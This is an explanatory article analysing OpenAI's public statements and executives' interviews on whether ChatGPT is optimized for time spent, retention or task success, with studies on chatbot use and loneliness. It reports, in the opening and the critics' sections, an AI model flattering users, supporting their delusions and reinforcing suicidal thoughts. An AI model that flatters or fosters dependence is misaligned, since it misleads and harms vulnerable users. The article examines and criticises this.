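# OpenAI's public statements on what it optimizes ChatGPT for

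## The August 2025 statement and the measures it names

OpenAI's main public document on how it judges its chatbot, ChatGPT, is a short post of 4 August 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. In it the company wrote that it cares more about whether people get done what they came to do than about how long they stay. Its executives have since repeated and qualified this, and in January 2026 OpenAI included a promise not to optimize for time spent in its advertising principles.

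Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT was on track to reach 700 million weekly users that week, up from 500 million at the end of March. In late April, OpenAI had released an update that made the model sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them instead of telling them what was accurate or useful. *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* (techyes) also mentions a Rolling Stone story about people whose loved ones believed they had "awakened" chatbots that supported their religious delusions.

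### The text, clause by clause

OpenAI begins the statement by saying that people should use ChatGPT to make progress, learn something or solve a problem, "and then get back to your life". Soon after, it writes, "Instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks ..."

In that sentence, "instead of" suggests that one measure has replaced another, but "care more" only ranks them. Taken strictly, OpenAI has stated that task success takes priority over time and clicks. A company could track minutes on every internal dashboard and still publish the same sentence in good faith, as long as it put task success first whenever the two conflicted. The wording also fits either a slight or a strong preference.

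OpenAI also pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", because it says returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is an inference, since people also return to things out of habit. OpenAI does not explain what it would do if a change to ChatGPT brought people back more often but completed fewer of their tasks.

The company then argues that its interests match its users'. If ChatGPT helps people, it says, they will want it to do more and will "subscribe for the long haul". The argument has some force, because a flat monthly fee brings in the same money whether a subscriber chats for ten minutes or ten hours. But it applies directly only to people who pay, and most do not. In a March 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen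 users.

Later in the post, OpenAI makes its strongest claim about time: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." The word "often" allows for exceptions, and some of OpenAI's own examples look like exceptions. The post gives three sample requests: preparing for a hard conversation with a boss, understanding lab results, and untangling one's thoughts when stuck. Explaining lab results has a clear end, but rehearsing the conversation may well go better if it takes longer, and someone who wants a "sounding board" has no obvious stopping point. At the other extreme, OpenAI cites ChatGPT Agent, which carries out errands such as booking a doctor's appointment while the person is out of the app, so time in the app doesn't show whether it succeeded.

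Most of the remaining text concerns healthy use. OpenAI admits that in some instances, which it calls rare, GPT-4o failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It announces reminders to take a break during long sessions, starting that day, and describes work with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. The statement ends with OpenAI's "one test", which is whether its own people would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support. This is a decent question for employees to ask themselves, but nobody outside the company could apply it.

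The post's omissions also matter to anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to it. OpenAI does not define "having done what you came for", give a figure for it (such as the share of visits that end in success), or promise to publish either. The closest it comes is a remark, prompted by the April update, that it is improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", but it does not name the measure. Its promise to "share more" closes the passage on outside experts and does not concern metrics. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) concludes from usage data that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, but these findings do not show whether the tasks went well.

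News reports were imprecise about some of this. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* reported that OpenAI measures success by return visits and not by session length, which makes return visits the main measure and omits task success. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quoted OpenAI as denying any attempt to maximize time spent, but the quoted sentences appear neither in a copy of the post that a reader saved on 5 August 2025 nor in a copy from June 2026. The two copies have the same body text, so there is no sign that OpenAI quietly revised its wording. They differ only in the page's address, the author line, and the topic label, which first read "Product" and later also included "Safety".

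### What the measures mean

Several quantities are in play here, and people often run them together.

| Measure | Definition | Place in the August 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | The minutes a person uses a product, per visit or added up over a day or week | Ranks below task success |
| Active users | The number of different people who use a product at least once in a day, week or month | No figure; Turley gave one the same day |
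| Return rate | How often existing users come back, for example the share who return the next day | OpenAI watches returns, in a form it does not specify |
| Retention | The share of people who started using a product and still use it after a set period, such as three months | A possible reading of "return"; no figure |
| Task success | Whether a person got done what they came to do | OpenAI's main concern, without a definition |

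A count of active users does not measure how many users return. Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu pointed out in *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, a 2010 note from Google, that a weekly count could in theory rise even if every user left each week and new users replaced them. Nobody seriously thinks this is happening to ChatGPT, but a jump from 500 to 700 million weekly users does not by itself show how many of the 500 million came back. That requires a measure of retention, which Rodden and colleagues illustrated as the percentage of one week's users who are still active three months later.

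"Engagement" is less specific than any of the terms in the table. It means how much and how often people use a product, and can refer to time, messages or visits. Google's Gmail team, for example, measured it as the share of active users who opened their mail on five or more days in the past week, and found that this strongly predicted who would stay in the longer run. Return visits count as engagement by that standard, so a company's statement that it does not optimize for engagement is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

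Task success is the hardest of the measures to obtain. Rodden and colleagues included several older laboratory measures under it, such as time per task, the percentage of tasks completed and the error rate. They warned that a website's operators may not be able to tell from its logs which task a visitor had in mind. OpenAI can identify the task more easily because people type what they want into ChatGPT, but it is harder to tell whether they succeeded. A person who got a good answer and a person who gave up in annoyance may both stop typing, and the talk with the boss takes place outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI can't observe how it went.

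### How visits can get shorter while hours go up

Microsoft ran into this problem with its search engine, Bing, years before ChatGPT existed. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that gave some users very poor search results. The experiment was an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. In the group with the poor results, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search repeatedly and the advertisements looked better next to useless results. Bing's executives had made both measures long-term goals, so a team that relied on them would have made the search engine worse.

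Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting total use into factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session here is a stretch of activity that begins with a query and ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. They wanted sessions per user to rise, on the view that satisfied people come more often. They wanted queries per task to fall, provided that people complete the task, because a fall can also mean that people are giving up. Tasks are hard to pick out of the data, so they used queries per session as a stand-in. They left out the number of users because the design of an A/B test fixes how many people see each version.

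OpenAI's position in 2025 is similar in favoring more visits, less time per visit, and a completed task at the end. The precedent gives this position credibility, but OpenAI also assumes that people return because they are satisfied. Microsoft's researchers made that assumption about a search engine, and few people use search engines for companionship.

The same arithmetic works for time. Weekly minutes per person are the number of visits multiplied by the minutes per visit. Take an imaginary user who opens ChatGPT three times a week for 20 minutes each time, which makes 60 minutes. After some improvement the visits shrink to 12 minutes, but there are now six of them:

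- before: 3 visits × 20 minutes = 60 minutes a week
- after: 6 visits × 12 minutes = 72 minutes a week

Time per visit has dropped by 40% and weekly time has risen by 20%. At 12 minutes a visit, five visits would keep the weekly total at 60 minutes, and any more would raise it. A report that this person spends less time in ChatGPT and a report that they spend more can therefore both be right, if the first measures time per visit and the second measures time per week. Total time across ChatGPT also depends on the number of users. Going from 500 to 700 million weekly users would raise total minutes by 40% if the average time per user stayed the same.

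Three explanations fit the imaginary user's numbers. She may be getting answers faster and so bringing more errands. The answers may have become worse, so that a job that used to take one sitting now takes several, as with the Bing bug. Or she may have fallen into the habit of checking in. Nobody can tell from minutes and visits alone which explanation is true. A measure of task success would at least expose the bad answers, which is why the missing definition is such a large gap.

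### Four places where a company can optimize

To optimize is to choose among options by some measure, and a company does this in more than one place. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) made this point about recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a person sees. A company can use a measure in training to shape what the software learns, at launch to decide which changes to prefer, or at serving to adjust the running system directly. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes an "optimization stack", in which people's decisions about how to design the system sit above whatever the system itself maximizes. For ChatGPT, it helps to distinguish between the training signal, the choice of which version to release, the goals the company sets its teams, and revenue.

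*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the April update, describes the training signal. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The list does not mention time spent using ChatGPT, though it ends with "and so on".

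The decision to release a version is separate from its training. Once a candidate version looks good and has gone through safety checks, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", which it does not specify. Choosing which version to release can favor behavior that training did not reward. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot without ever rewarding long conversations, releases the one that people used longest, and does the same at the next update. The chatbot would probably drift toward longer conversations.

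Goals affect the model less directly. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was only on the verge of it in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). A team could meet this goal with visits of any length because it counts people, but it still shapes what the team builds. Bing is again an example of how a goal can go wrong. Many projects there had incentives to increase query share and revenue per search, both of which rose when the results were bad.

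Revenue is the last of the four. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* announced record numbers of daily and weekly users and attributed the growth to a "flywheel" of computing power, research, products and monetization. In its March 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI also cited as a sign of momentum that total time spent in ChatGPT was four times that of the next largest AI app. This shows that OpenAI has a figure for time spent and is pleased when it is large, but not that the figure guides its decisions.

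A statement about optimization can be true of OpenAI's training but false of its release decisions, company goals or revenue. OpenAI could keep time spent out of its reward signals but let it decide which version to release, or keep it out of both and still earn more when people stay longer. The August post does little to distinguish these cases, because the word "optimizing" appears only in its title. In the body, OpenAI writes about measuring success, caring and paying attention. Measuring success sounds most like company goals. The remark that OpenAI "changed how we use feedback" after April probably concerns training, and the passage on subscriptions concerns revenue. OpenAI does not say which version of ChatGPT it would release if one finished more tasks and the other kept more people talking.

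## OpenAI's case, in the words of Nick Turley and Sam Altman

Nick Turley worked on the August 2025 post, and within days he was making its point more bluntly than OpenAI had in writing. He spoke first to the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, in *Inside ChatGPT*, recorded the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5. Rachitsky asked whether figures he had seen were accurate, which suggested that about 90% of ChatGPT's users were still using it after one month and about 80% after six. In Rachitsky's transcript, *Nick Turley*, Turley declines to confirm the figures but says retention "is actually the thing we look at" and adds, "We don't care at all how much time you spend in the product."

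The post had ranked time spent below task success, but Turley gave it no weight at all. He reasoned that OpenAI's incentive is to solve people's problems, since people who like ChatGPT will subscribe, and that the company gains nothing by keeping them there for long. He said he would be pleased to find them still using it three months later.

Turley returned to incentives when Rachitsky asked about the sycophantic update of April 2025, quoting a saying often credited to the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." He said OpenAI does not profit from flattery, so he could sincerely call the update a bug. This is OpenAI's strongest argument, because every software company releases faulty products, and outsiders mostly want to know whether the company profits from the faults and so has a reason to fix them slowly or not at all. Turley added that OpenAI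 now measures sycophancy with every release and that GPT-5 had improved on it.

His second long interview was with Alex Heath of The Verge. It was published as *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* and released as a podcast on 14 August 2025 under the title *ChatGPT chief Nick Turley doesn't want you too attached to AI*. By then OpenAI had replaced the older GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and some users were objecting strongly. Heath read him Reddit comments from people who said they had lost their only friend overnight. Turley answered that this didn't feel like something he had wanted to build into ChatGPT, and that he saw it as a side effect to take seriously and study. He said the goal was to help people with their long-term problems, which "oftentimes" meant less time in the product. He also said that in social media, business incentives conflict with doing the right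 thing, and that he saw no such conflict at OpenAI.

Heath also asked why OpenAI was bringing GPT-4o back if its usage figures looked healthy without it. Turley said that decisions driven by near-term metrics usually ruin a product. Restoring GPT-4o counts in his favor, because OpenAI used computing power on something its usage figures didn't require. But the unhappy users had often become attached to the model they wanted back.

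### Altman on reliance, addiction and "usage-maxxing"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked less about how long people use ChatGPT and more about how relying on it affects them. In a post on X on 11 August 2025, which Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes at length, he described two kinds of user. One gets good advice, makes progress toward their own goals and grows more satisfied with life over the years. The other feels better after talking to ChatGPT but is "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)".

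The second user would look like a success on most of the measures a company can easily collect, because they come back, probably give good ratings, and may well pay. Altman was conceding that users can be satisfied without benefiting, which OpenAI had not conceded when it treated return visits as a sign of usefulness. He still thought the company had a good chance of getting this right, partly because it has better ways to measure how it is doing than earlier technology companies had. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces the end of the post, where Altman suggests that ChatGPT can ask users how they are doing with their short- and long-term goals. This is more specific than anything in OpenAI's post from the week before, but it relies on users' own reports, and the person Altman worries about would presumably report feeling better.

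At a dinner with reporters that week, described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman also said that only a very small percentage of people were in "parasocial" relationships with ChatGPT, meaning one-sided attachments like those that fans form with celebrities. With 700 million weekly users, even a tenth of one percent would be 700,000 people. A few days earlier he had told the video host Cleo Abram (2025), in *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next*, that he takes inspiration from what the "top 5% of most engaged users" do. He was talking about people who use ChatGPT to think harder and learn more, so he wasn't praising long sessions, but the remark does suggest that he first associates heavy use with something good.

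In mid-October 2025, Altman announced a friendlier ChatGPT. In a post that Defector's *Soon ChatGPT will be able to botch math problems* quotes, he wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot more cautious because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious issues and could be less cautious. He promised a version that would act like a friend to those who asked for it, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing", as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* also reported.

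"Usage-maxxing" is internet slang for pushing usage as high as possible. Altman's denial is narrower than Turley's because it concerns the motive for a single change. Outsiders can't verify a motive, and a company that did want more usage might have released the same feature. It is easier to hold Altman to the other half of his sentence. If ChatGPT acts like a friend only when people want it to, it should not do so by default.

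About two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) held a livestream with Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A viewer wrote that people at OpenAI had warned about addictive technology, yet Sora, the company's app for AI-generated videos, copied TikTok, and ChatGPT might get advertising. The viewer asked why OpenAI was repeating the pattern. Altman said that he was worried too, that OpenAI would make mistakes and try to roll back models that caused problems, and that "you'll have to just judge us on our actions". As an example, he said OpenAI would cancel Sora if it turned out to be "super addictive and not about creation".

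This is the most concrete statement either man has offered, because it names a product, a condition and a consequence, but it gives no indication of how OpenAI would decide that an app had become super addictive. The same answer ends with a hope that models can learn to optimize for "long-term satisfaction and well-being instead of just short-term signals", though the transcript doesn't separate the speakers here, so the words may be Pachocki's.

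Altman was warmer about companionship in that session than Turley had been in August. Asked whether there would ever be a ChatGPT for personal connection and reflection, he said "for sure". He thought it was "awesome" if people find empathy or friendship in a model, provided the model is honest about what it is. Turley had been reacting to people who called ChatGPT their *only* friend, so the two positions are compatible. But Altman's fits less well with the idea that people should finish what they came for and leave, because someone who comes for friendship has no task to finish.

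OpenAI's actions since then give mixed evidence. In February 2026 it was preparing to retire GPT-4o despite pleas from a small group of devoted users, although Altman had said in the livestream that he had no plans to retire it. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman, in a live podcast recording at the time, called relationships with chatbots something "we got to worry about more". A company that wanted usage above all would have had some reason to keep a model that people begged for, but also a reason to drop it, since running old models costs money.

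OpenAI canceled Sora in March 2026, about six months after launching it. The headline of The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) attributes the cancellation to addictiveness, but the article attributes it to the computing power that video used while rivals were advancing elsewhere. So Altman's promise about Sora was never tested. The article also recounts an interview from the summer of 2026 in which Altman described making himself learn TikTok while OpenAI was building Sora. Ten minutes before bed became an hour, and then three hours on a Saturday afternoon. He said he was enjoying it in the moment "like a drug", and he deleted the app. He evidently knows from experience that wanting to keep using something is weak evidence that it does any good.

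### The incentive argument

Turley does not ask people to take OpenAI's good intentions on trust. He points to how the company makes money, and the argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, so longer use brings in nothing extra.
2. Every answer uses computing power, so longer use costs OpenAI something.
3. Subscribers keep paying only as long as ChatGPT helps them.

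OpenAI should therefore want to give good answers quickly and let people leave. Turley based this argument on the fee and the renewals in his August interviews. He discussed the cost of computing in March 2026 on BG2Pod, a technology investors' podcast (*ChatGPT*, 2026).

**The flat fee.** Within a single month, this step is simply correct. What OpenAI earns from a subscriber in that month is

monthly profit = fee − (cost per answer × number of answers)

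and more answers can only lower it. But OpenAI also cares how many months the subscriber stays, and that may depend on how much she uses ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she pays $20 a month and each answer costs one cent. If a constant share of subscribers cancels every month, the average stay is one divided by that share.

- light use: 300 answers a month, $17 profit a month, 10% cancel each month, so 10 months and $170 in all
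- heavy use: 600 answers a month, $14 profit a month, 5% cancel each month, so 20 months and $280 in all

OpenAI makes less profit from the heavy user each month but much more overall. In this example, doubling her use would pay off for OpenAI if it brought the cancellation rate below about 8%. Streaming services have the same incentive to keep people watching even though they charge a flat fee, because people who stop watching tend to cancel. Turley cited Netflix to Heath as an example of how large a consumer subscription business can become.

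None of this makes time spent in ChatGPT valuable in itself. If a quick, accurate answer keeps a subscriber as well as a long evening's chat does, the quick answer is better for business. But which of the two keeps people longer depends on how users behave, and can't be inferred from the fact that they pay a fee.

The flat fee may not last, either. Turley told BG2Pod that an unlimited plan may now make as little sense as "an unlimited electricity plan", because the heaviest users want more and more computing power. He expects pricing to change significantly. If OpenAI charges by use, it will earn more when people use more, and Turley will have to revise his claim that it has no incentive to prolong use. But OpenAI would probably charge for computing power rather than time. An agent that worked on a spreadsheet overnight would run up a large bill while its user slept, whereas an hour of small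 talk might cost very little. Users would also have a reason to stop if they could see their bill growing.

The computing power needed to produce answers gives OpenAI a reason not to prolong chats, mainly because that power is scarce. Turley described OpenAI's chips as "zero sum," so a pointless hour of chat takes capacity away from other uses even if the electricity is cheap. He gave no sign that the shortage was about to end.

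The cost of computing gives OpenAI less reason to limit ordinary conversation than demanding work. In the October livestream Altman said that the price of a given level of machine intelligence had been falling about fortyfold a year. At that rate, the saving from keeping conversations short soon becomes trivial. Turley told BG2Pod that the amount of computing power a user consumes "correlates pretty well" with the value they get. He was thinking above all of businesses with demanding workflows, for whom that is plausible. It would be a bad guide to the value ChatGPT gives someone who talks to it every night because they are lonely.

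People pay for what they want, which usually helps them but sometimes does not. In his August post, Altman had described people who feel better after each conversation while their lives get worse. Such people have good reason to renew their subscriptions. A possible example came that same week, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o but, as Windows Central reported, required a $20 subscription to use it. Some of those who had written about losing a friend presumably paid, but their payments don't show whether the friendship was good for them.

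OpenAI originally kept GPT-4 for paying customers. When a cheaper successor, GPT-4o, became available, the company gave it to everyone, and Turley says both revenue and retention went up. He takes this as support for a general rule that making ChatGPT more useful also brings in more money. One episode can't prove the rule, but the decision is some evidence that OpenAI believes it.

#### Free users and heavy users

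Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Turley told Heath that the last published figure he could recall was 20 million subscribers, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, or about one subscriber for every 35 users. By March 2026 the ratio was closer to one in 18.

Turley called free users a "funnel" from which OpenAI can draw people who are willing to pay. Each extra minute they use ChatGPT costs OpenAI money and brings in no fee, which on its own makes the argument even stronger. But a free user's value to OpenAI also depends on whether they later subscribe. It is roughly the chance that they subscribe, multiplied by the revenue from a subscriber, minus the cost of serving them until they do. OpenAI therefore has a reason to spend money on raising that chance, and a habit of using ChatGPT every day might raise it.

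The history of the subscription suggests that heavy users are the most likely to pay. Turley told both Rachitsky and BG2Pod that OpenAI needed a way to turn people away when its servers were full, and that a fee separated those who really needed ChatGPT from those who were less serious. OpenAI did not introduce subscriptions to align its interests with its users', and he says it discovered only later how well they suited its users. It has since added a $200 tier for people who want its most powerful models.

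That still leaves open whether heavier use leads people to subscribe. A programmer's job may lead them both to use ChatGPT heavily and to subscribe, in which case persuading a casual user to chat for longer would only raise OpenAI's costs. But if heavier use itself makes people more willing to pay, OpenAI has an incentive to encourage it. Turley's argument depends on which is true, and he has not said. OpenAI could find out with an A/B test that nudged some free users toward longer or more frequent use and counted how many went on to subscribe.

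He also qualified the argument himself. He told Heath that the product is free, people subscribe if they like it, and "there's no other angle there". Later in the same conversation, he declined to rule out advertising and said OpenAI was exploring whether to take a cut when people buy things through ChatGPT. Either would earn money from people who never subscribe. By March 2026 OpenAI was running advertising pilots, which he described to BG2Pod as a way to bring the technology to people who can't pay for it or have no credit card.

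### From task success to retention

In November 2025, OpenAI described its aim as "healthy engagement", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). They then quote a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, who said that OpenAI builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals and that it "also" pays attention to whether users return.

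Wong kept the order of the August post, with goals first and return visits second. In August Turley had told Rachitsky that OpenAI's business model does not reward "maximizing engagement or time spent". The company's phrase "healthy engagement" doesn't contradict him, since a company can pursue engagement without maximizing it, but it does make engagement the goal, qualified only by "healthy". Neither Wong nor the company defined that word in the article.

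Turley was most explicit about metrics in March 2026, when the BG2Pod interviewer listed some that might be on his daily dashboard, such as total users, paying subscribers, daily users, retention and engagement, and asked which one he was optimizing for. Turley first answered that the "true measure of success" is whether ChatGPT helps people do what they came to do, such as getting healthy, starting a company or filing taxes. He said OpenAI looks at weekly active users to see whether people are coming back, and at retention, but that there is no single thing to optimize for. The interviewer then asked him to divide 100 points among the metrics. Turley put all of them on long-term retention, reasoning that people who are still coming back after three months must be getting their problems solved.

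Turley had just called task success the true measure, but he could not give it points because it was not on the interviewer's list. A fair reading is that he cannot count task success, which he cares about most, and uses retention in its place. Kohavi and colleagues did much the same at Bing with sessions per user. Turley had not changed his mind since the summer, when he told Rachitsky that retention was what OpenAI looks at. In both years he named task success when asked about goals and retention when asked about numbers.

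So Turley's statements have changed little over time, and his two answers differed from the start. The difference matters because teams in a large company work toward numerical targets. If they use retention as a proxy for task success every time they have to choose, then OpenAI optimizes for retention in practice, even if its executives sincerely see it as a proxy. Turley's October 2025 memo to staff included a target for daily users.

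OpenAI can look at tasks more directly with classifiers, programs that sort conversations by topic without anyone reading them. He told BG2Pod that after a model update, the company wants to know which uses got better and which got worse. That sounds like the beginnings of a measure of task success, but he did not say how OpenAI judges whether a use has improved, or what happens when the results conflict with the retention figures.

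Long-term retention is still a better stand-in than most. Someone who opens ChatGPT only occasionally, for example to get help with a tax form, can count as retained after three months without having a daily habit. Both Rachitsky and the BG2Pod interviewer also remarked on ChatGPT's "smiling" retention curve, in which people drift away and then return months later. Turley says they return because it takes time to work out what they can delegate to an AI. The pattern fits usefulness better than compulsion, since people who have been away for months have had time to lose the habit. Turley acknowledges that part of the rise in retention may also reflect a better product and more talk about AI.

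His account of what has improved retention is less reassuring. He told Rachitsky that about a third of the gains came from better models, a third from features such as web search and memory, and a third from ordinary work such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. Search helps people get things done. But he counted the chatbot's "vibes", which a team works on by shaping its personality, as part of better models, and he described memory as letting ChatGPT "really get to know you over time". Personality and memory can make ChatGPT more useful, but they can also make it harder to leave, and either effect would raise three-month retention.

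## The objection that coming back every day is also engagement

Critics can accept that OpenAI gives little weight to time spent in ChatGPT but object that it still values return visits, which are also a measure of engagement. People come back to a product because it helped them, but also out of habit or attachment, or because it flatters them. A company that favors whatever brings people back may therefore build much the same chatbot as one that favors long sessions.

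### Hitzig, Krueger and Systrom

Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where she helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026 over its introduction of advertising, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a guest essay for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that OpenAI reportedly "already optimises for daily active users anyway", probably by making the model more flattering. She argued that this can make people feel more dependent on AI for support, and linked dependence to cases of "chatbot psychosis" and to allegations that ChatGPT had reinforced some users' suicidal thoughts.

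Hitzig relied on press reports for this charge and did not claim to have seen the optimization herself. The part about daily use needs little proof, since OpenAI had already written that it pays attention to whether users return daily, and Turley had given his staff a target for daily users. The claim about flattery is harder to prove because it depends on how OpenAI chose between versions of the model.

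Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had worried about return visits since before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, five years before OpenAI cited return visits as a sign of usefulness, an app called Replika was using OpenAI's language model to give people chatbot friends. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. OpenAI's staff had seen that Replika's most loyal users were also among its most worrying. Krueger thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some of her colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. "Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks," Krueger said, and some of the harm "was not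 only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways.

Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, said at a StartupGrind event in 2025 that some AI companies were trying to "juice engagement" as consumer internet companies had before them. His example was a chatbot that ends every answer with another question, as NDTV's *Instagram Co-Founder Slams AI Companies For 'Juicing Engagement' Through Chatbots* reported. A software vendor's summary, Eastgate Software's *AI chatbots are juicing engagement instead of being useful*, says he criticized both time spent and daily active users as inflated metrics. But a closing question mostly makes the current visit longer and gives people little reason to open the app the next day, so his example is better evidence about minutes and messages than about whether people come back.

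*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models how habit affects usage figures. The model splits a user into a reflective part, which knows whether more of the product is worth having, and an impulsive part, which takes over each decision with a fixed probability. If the impulsive part never takes over, longer sessions mean happier users, but if it sometimes does, a company can't infer from usage how much users benefit.

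That model concerns the length of a session, but the reasoning carries over to return visits. Imagine someone who has a real use for ChatGPT on two days a week and who opens it on impulse, with probability *p*, on each of the other five:

expected days of use per week = 2 + 5*p*

Without the impulse, she uses ChatGPT on two days. If *p* is 0.6, she uses it on five but gets nothing more done. Her habit would raise a count of daily users but not three-month retention, since she already counted as retained. The objection is therefore stronger against a target for daily users than against the long-term retention that Turley prefers. It also applies to long-term retention when habit or attachment keeps someone who would otherwise have left.

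### The case for counting returns

A general assistant that nobody uses twice has probably failed, but some chatbots can help without a return visit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a randomized trial with adults in the United States and Britain, found that a single session reduced distress over a breakup compared with only filling in questionnaires. The main measurement came a week later. Most people need help with everyday tasks far more often than with breakups, though, so they should return to an assistant that handles those tasks well.

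Long-term retention is also harder to inflate than minutes of use, and social media companies have some evidence for this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. Facebook switched off some quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time within three weeks, but recovered the loss and more within three months. In both cases, a company that looked only at the first few weeks would have made the wrong choice.

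Some evidence in the same paper supports the critics. Several platforms reported that people with a chronological feed spent less time and came back less than people whose feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and that the gap lasted for months or years. So ranking for clicks and watch time raised retention too. Optimizing for long-term retention protects users from tricks they get tired of, such as clickbait, but not from things they never tire of. Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action on a particular item, separate from retention, so the dispute is partly about terminology, but that distinction doesn't show that daily use is good for users.

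Theoretical work supports the idea that platforms can benefit from planning for the long term. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform that can serve its users badly if it ranks purely by engagement, but can come close to the best possible result for both engagement and user benefit if it gives enough weight to the future. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest runs down during long use, so a pause can increase engagement in the long run. These results make OpenAI's preference for short visits more believable as a business strategy but weaker evidence of restraint, because a company that wanted as much use as possible over a year might also keep visits short.

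OpenAI's defenders can also point to competition. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 35% of its trial participants already used rival assistants such as Gemini or Claude more than a few times a week. People who can compare assistants will probably drop one that gives worse answers, but they may also drop one that flatters them less. Using a chatbot can also change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws partly on the same trial, reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

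### What the OpenAI and MIT studies measured

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025, and both sides of this argument cite them. In one of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of ChatGPT's voice mode through a pop-up with 11 questions. They received 4,076 responses in November 2024, of which 2,333 came from a random sample of voice users and 1,743 from "power users", who were among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

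The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, but in both groups only a minority called it a friend. Their conversations differed more. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content and found almost none in most power users' conversations, but a small number of power users showed it in more than half of theirs. An average over all ChatGPT users would hide this small group almost completely.

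For the second study, Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28.

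People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and saw less of other people. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and disrupts the rest of life. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the heaviest users fared worst on average, both mentally and socially. The link was modest. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 between total time and change in socializing, so differences in time account for about 5% of the variation in that change.

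This does not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants choose how long to use it. People who started with less social contact later used ChatGPT slightly more, which suggests that isolation leads to some of the use. Fang and colleagues still found the link after adjusting for where each person started, but that adjustment can't account for what happened during the month. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might see fewer people and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

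The trial also had no comparison group of people who used no chatbot, and about three-fifths of the recruits did not finish. Dependence and heavy use overlap almost by definition. In *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Jason Phang described the results to Platformer as "correlations from a preliminary study". Platformer's columnist took them to suggest that lonely people are more likely to seek emotional bonds with chatbots. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish either that explanation or that chatbots cause harm.

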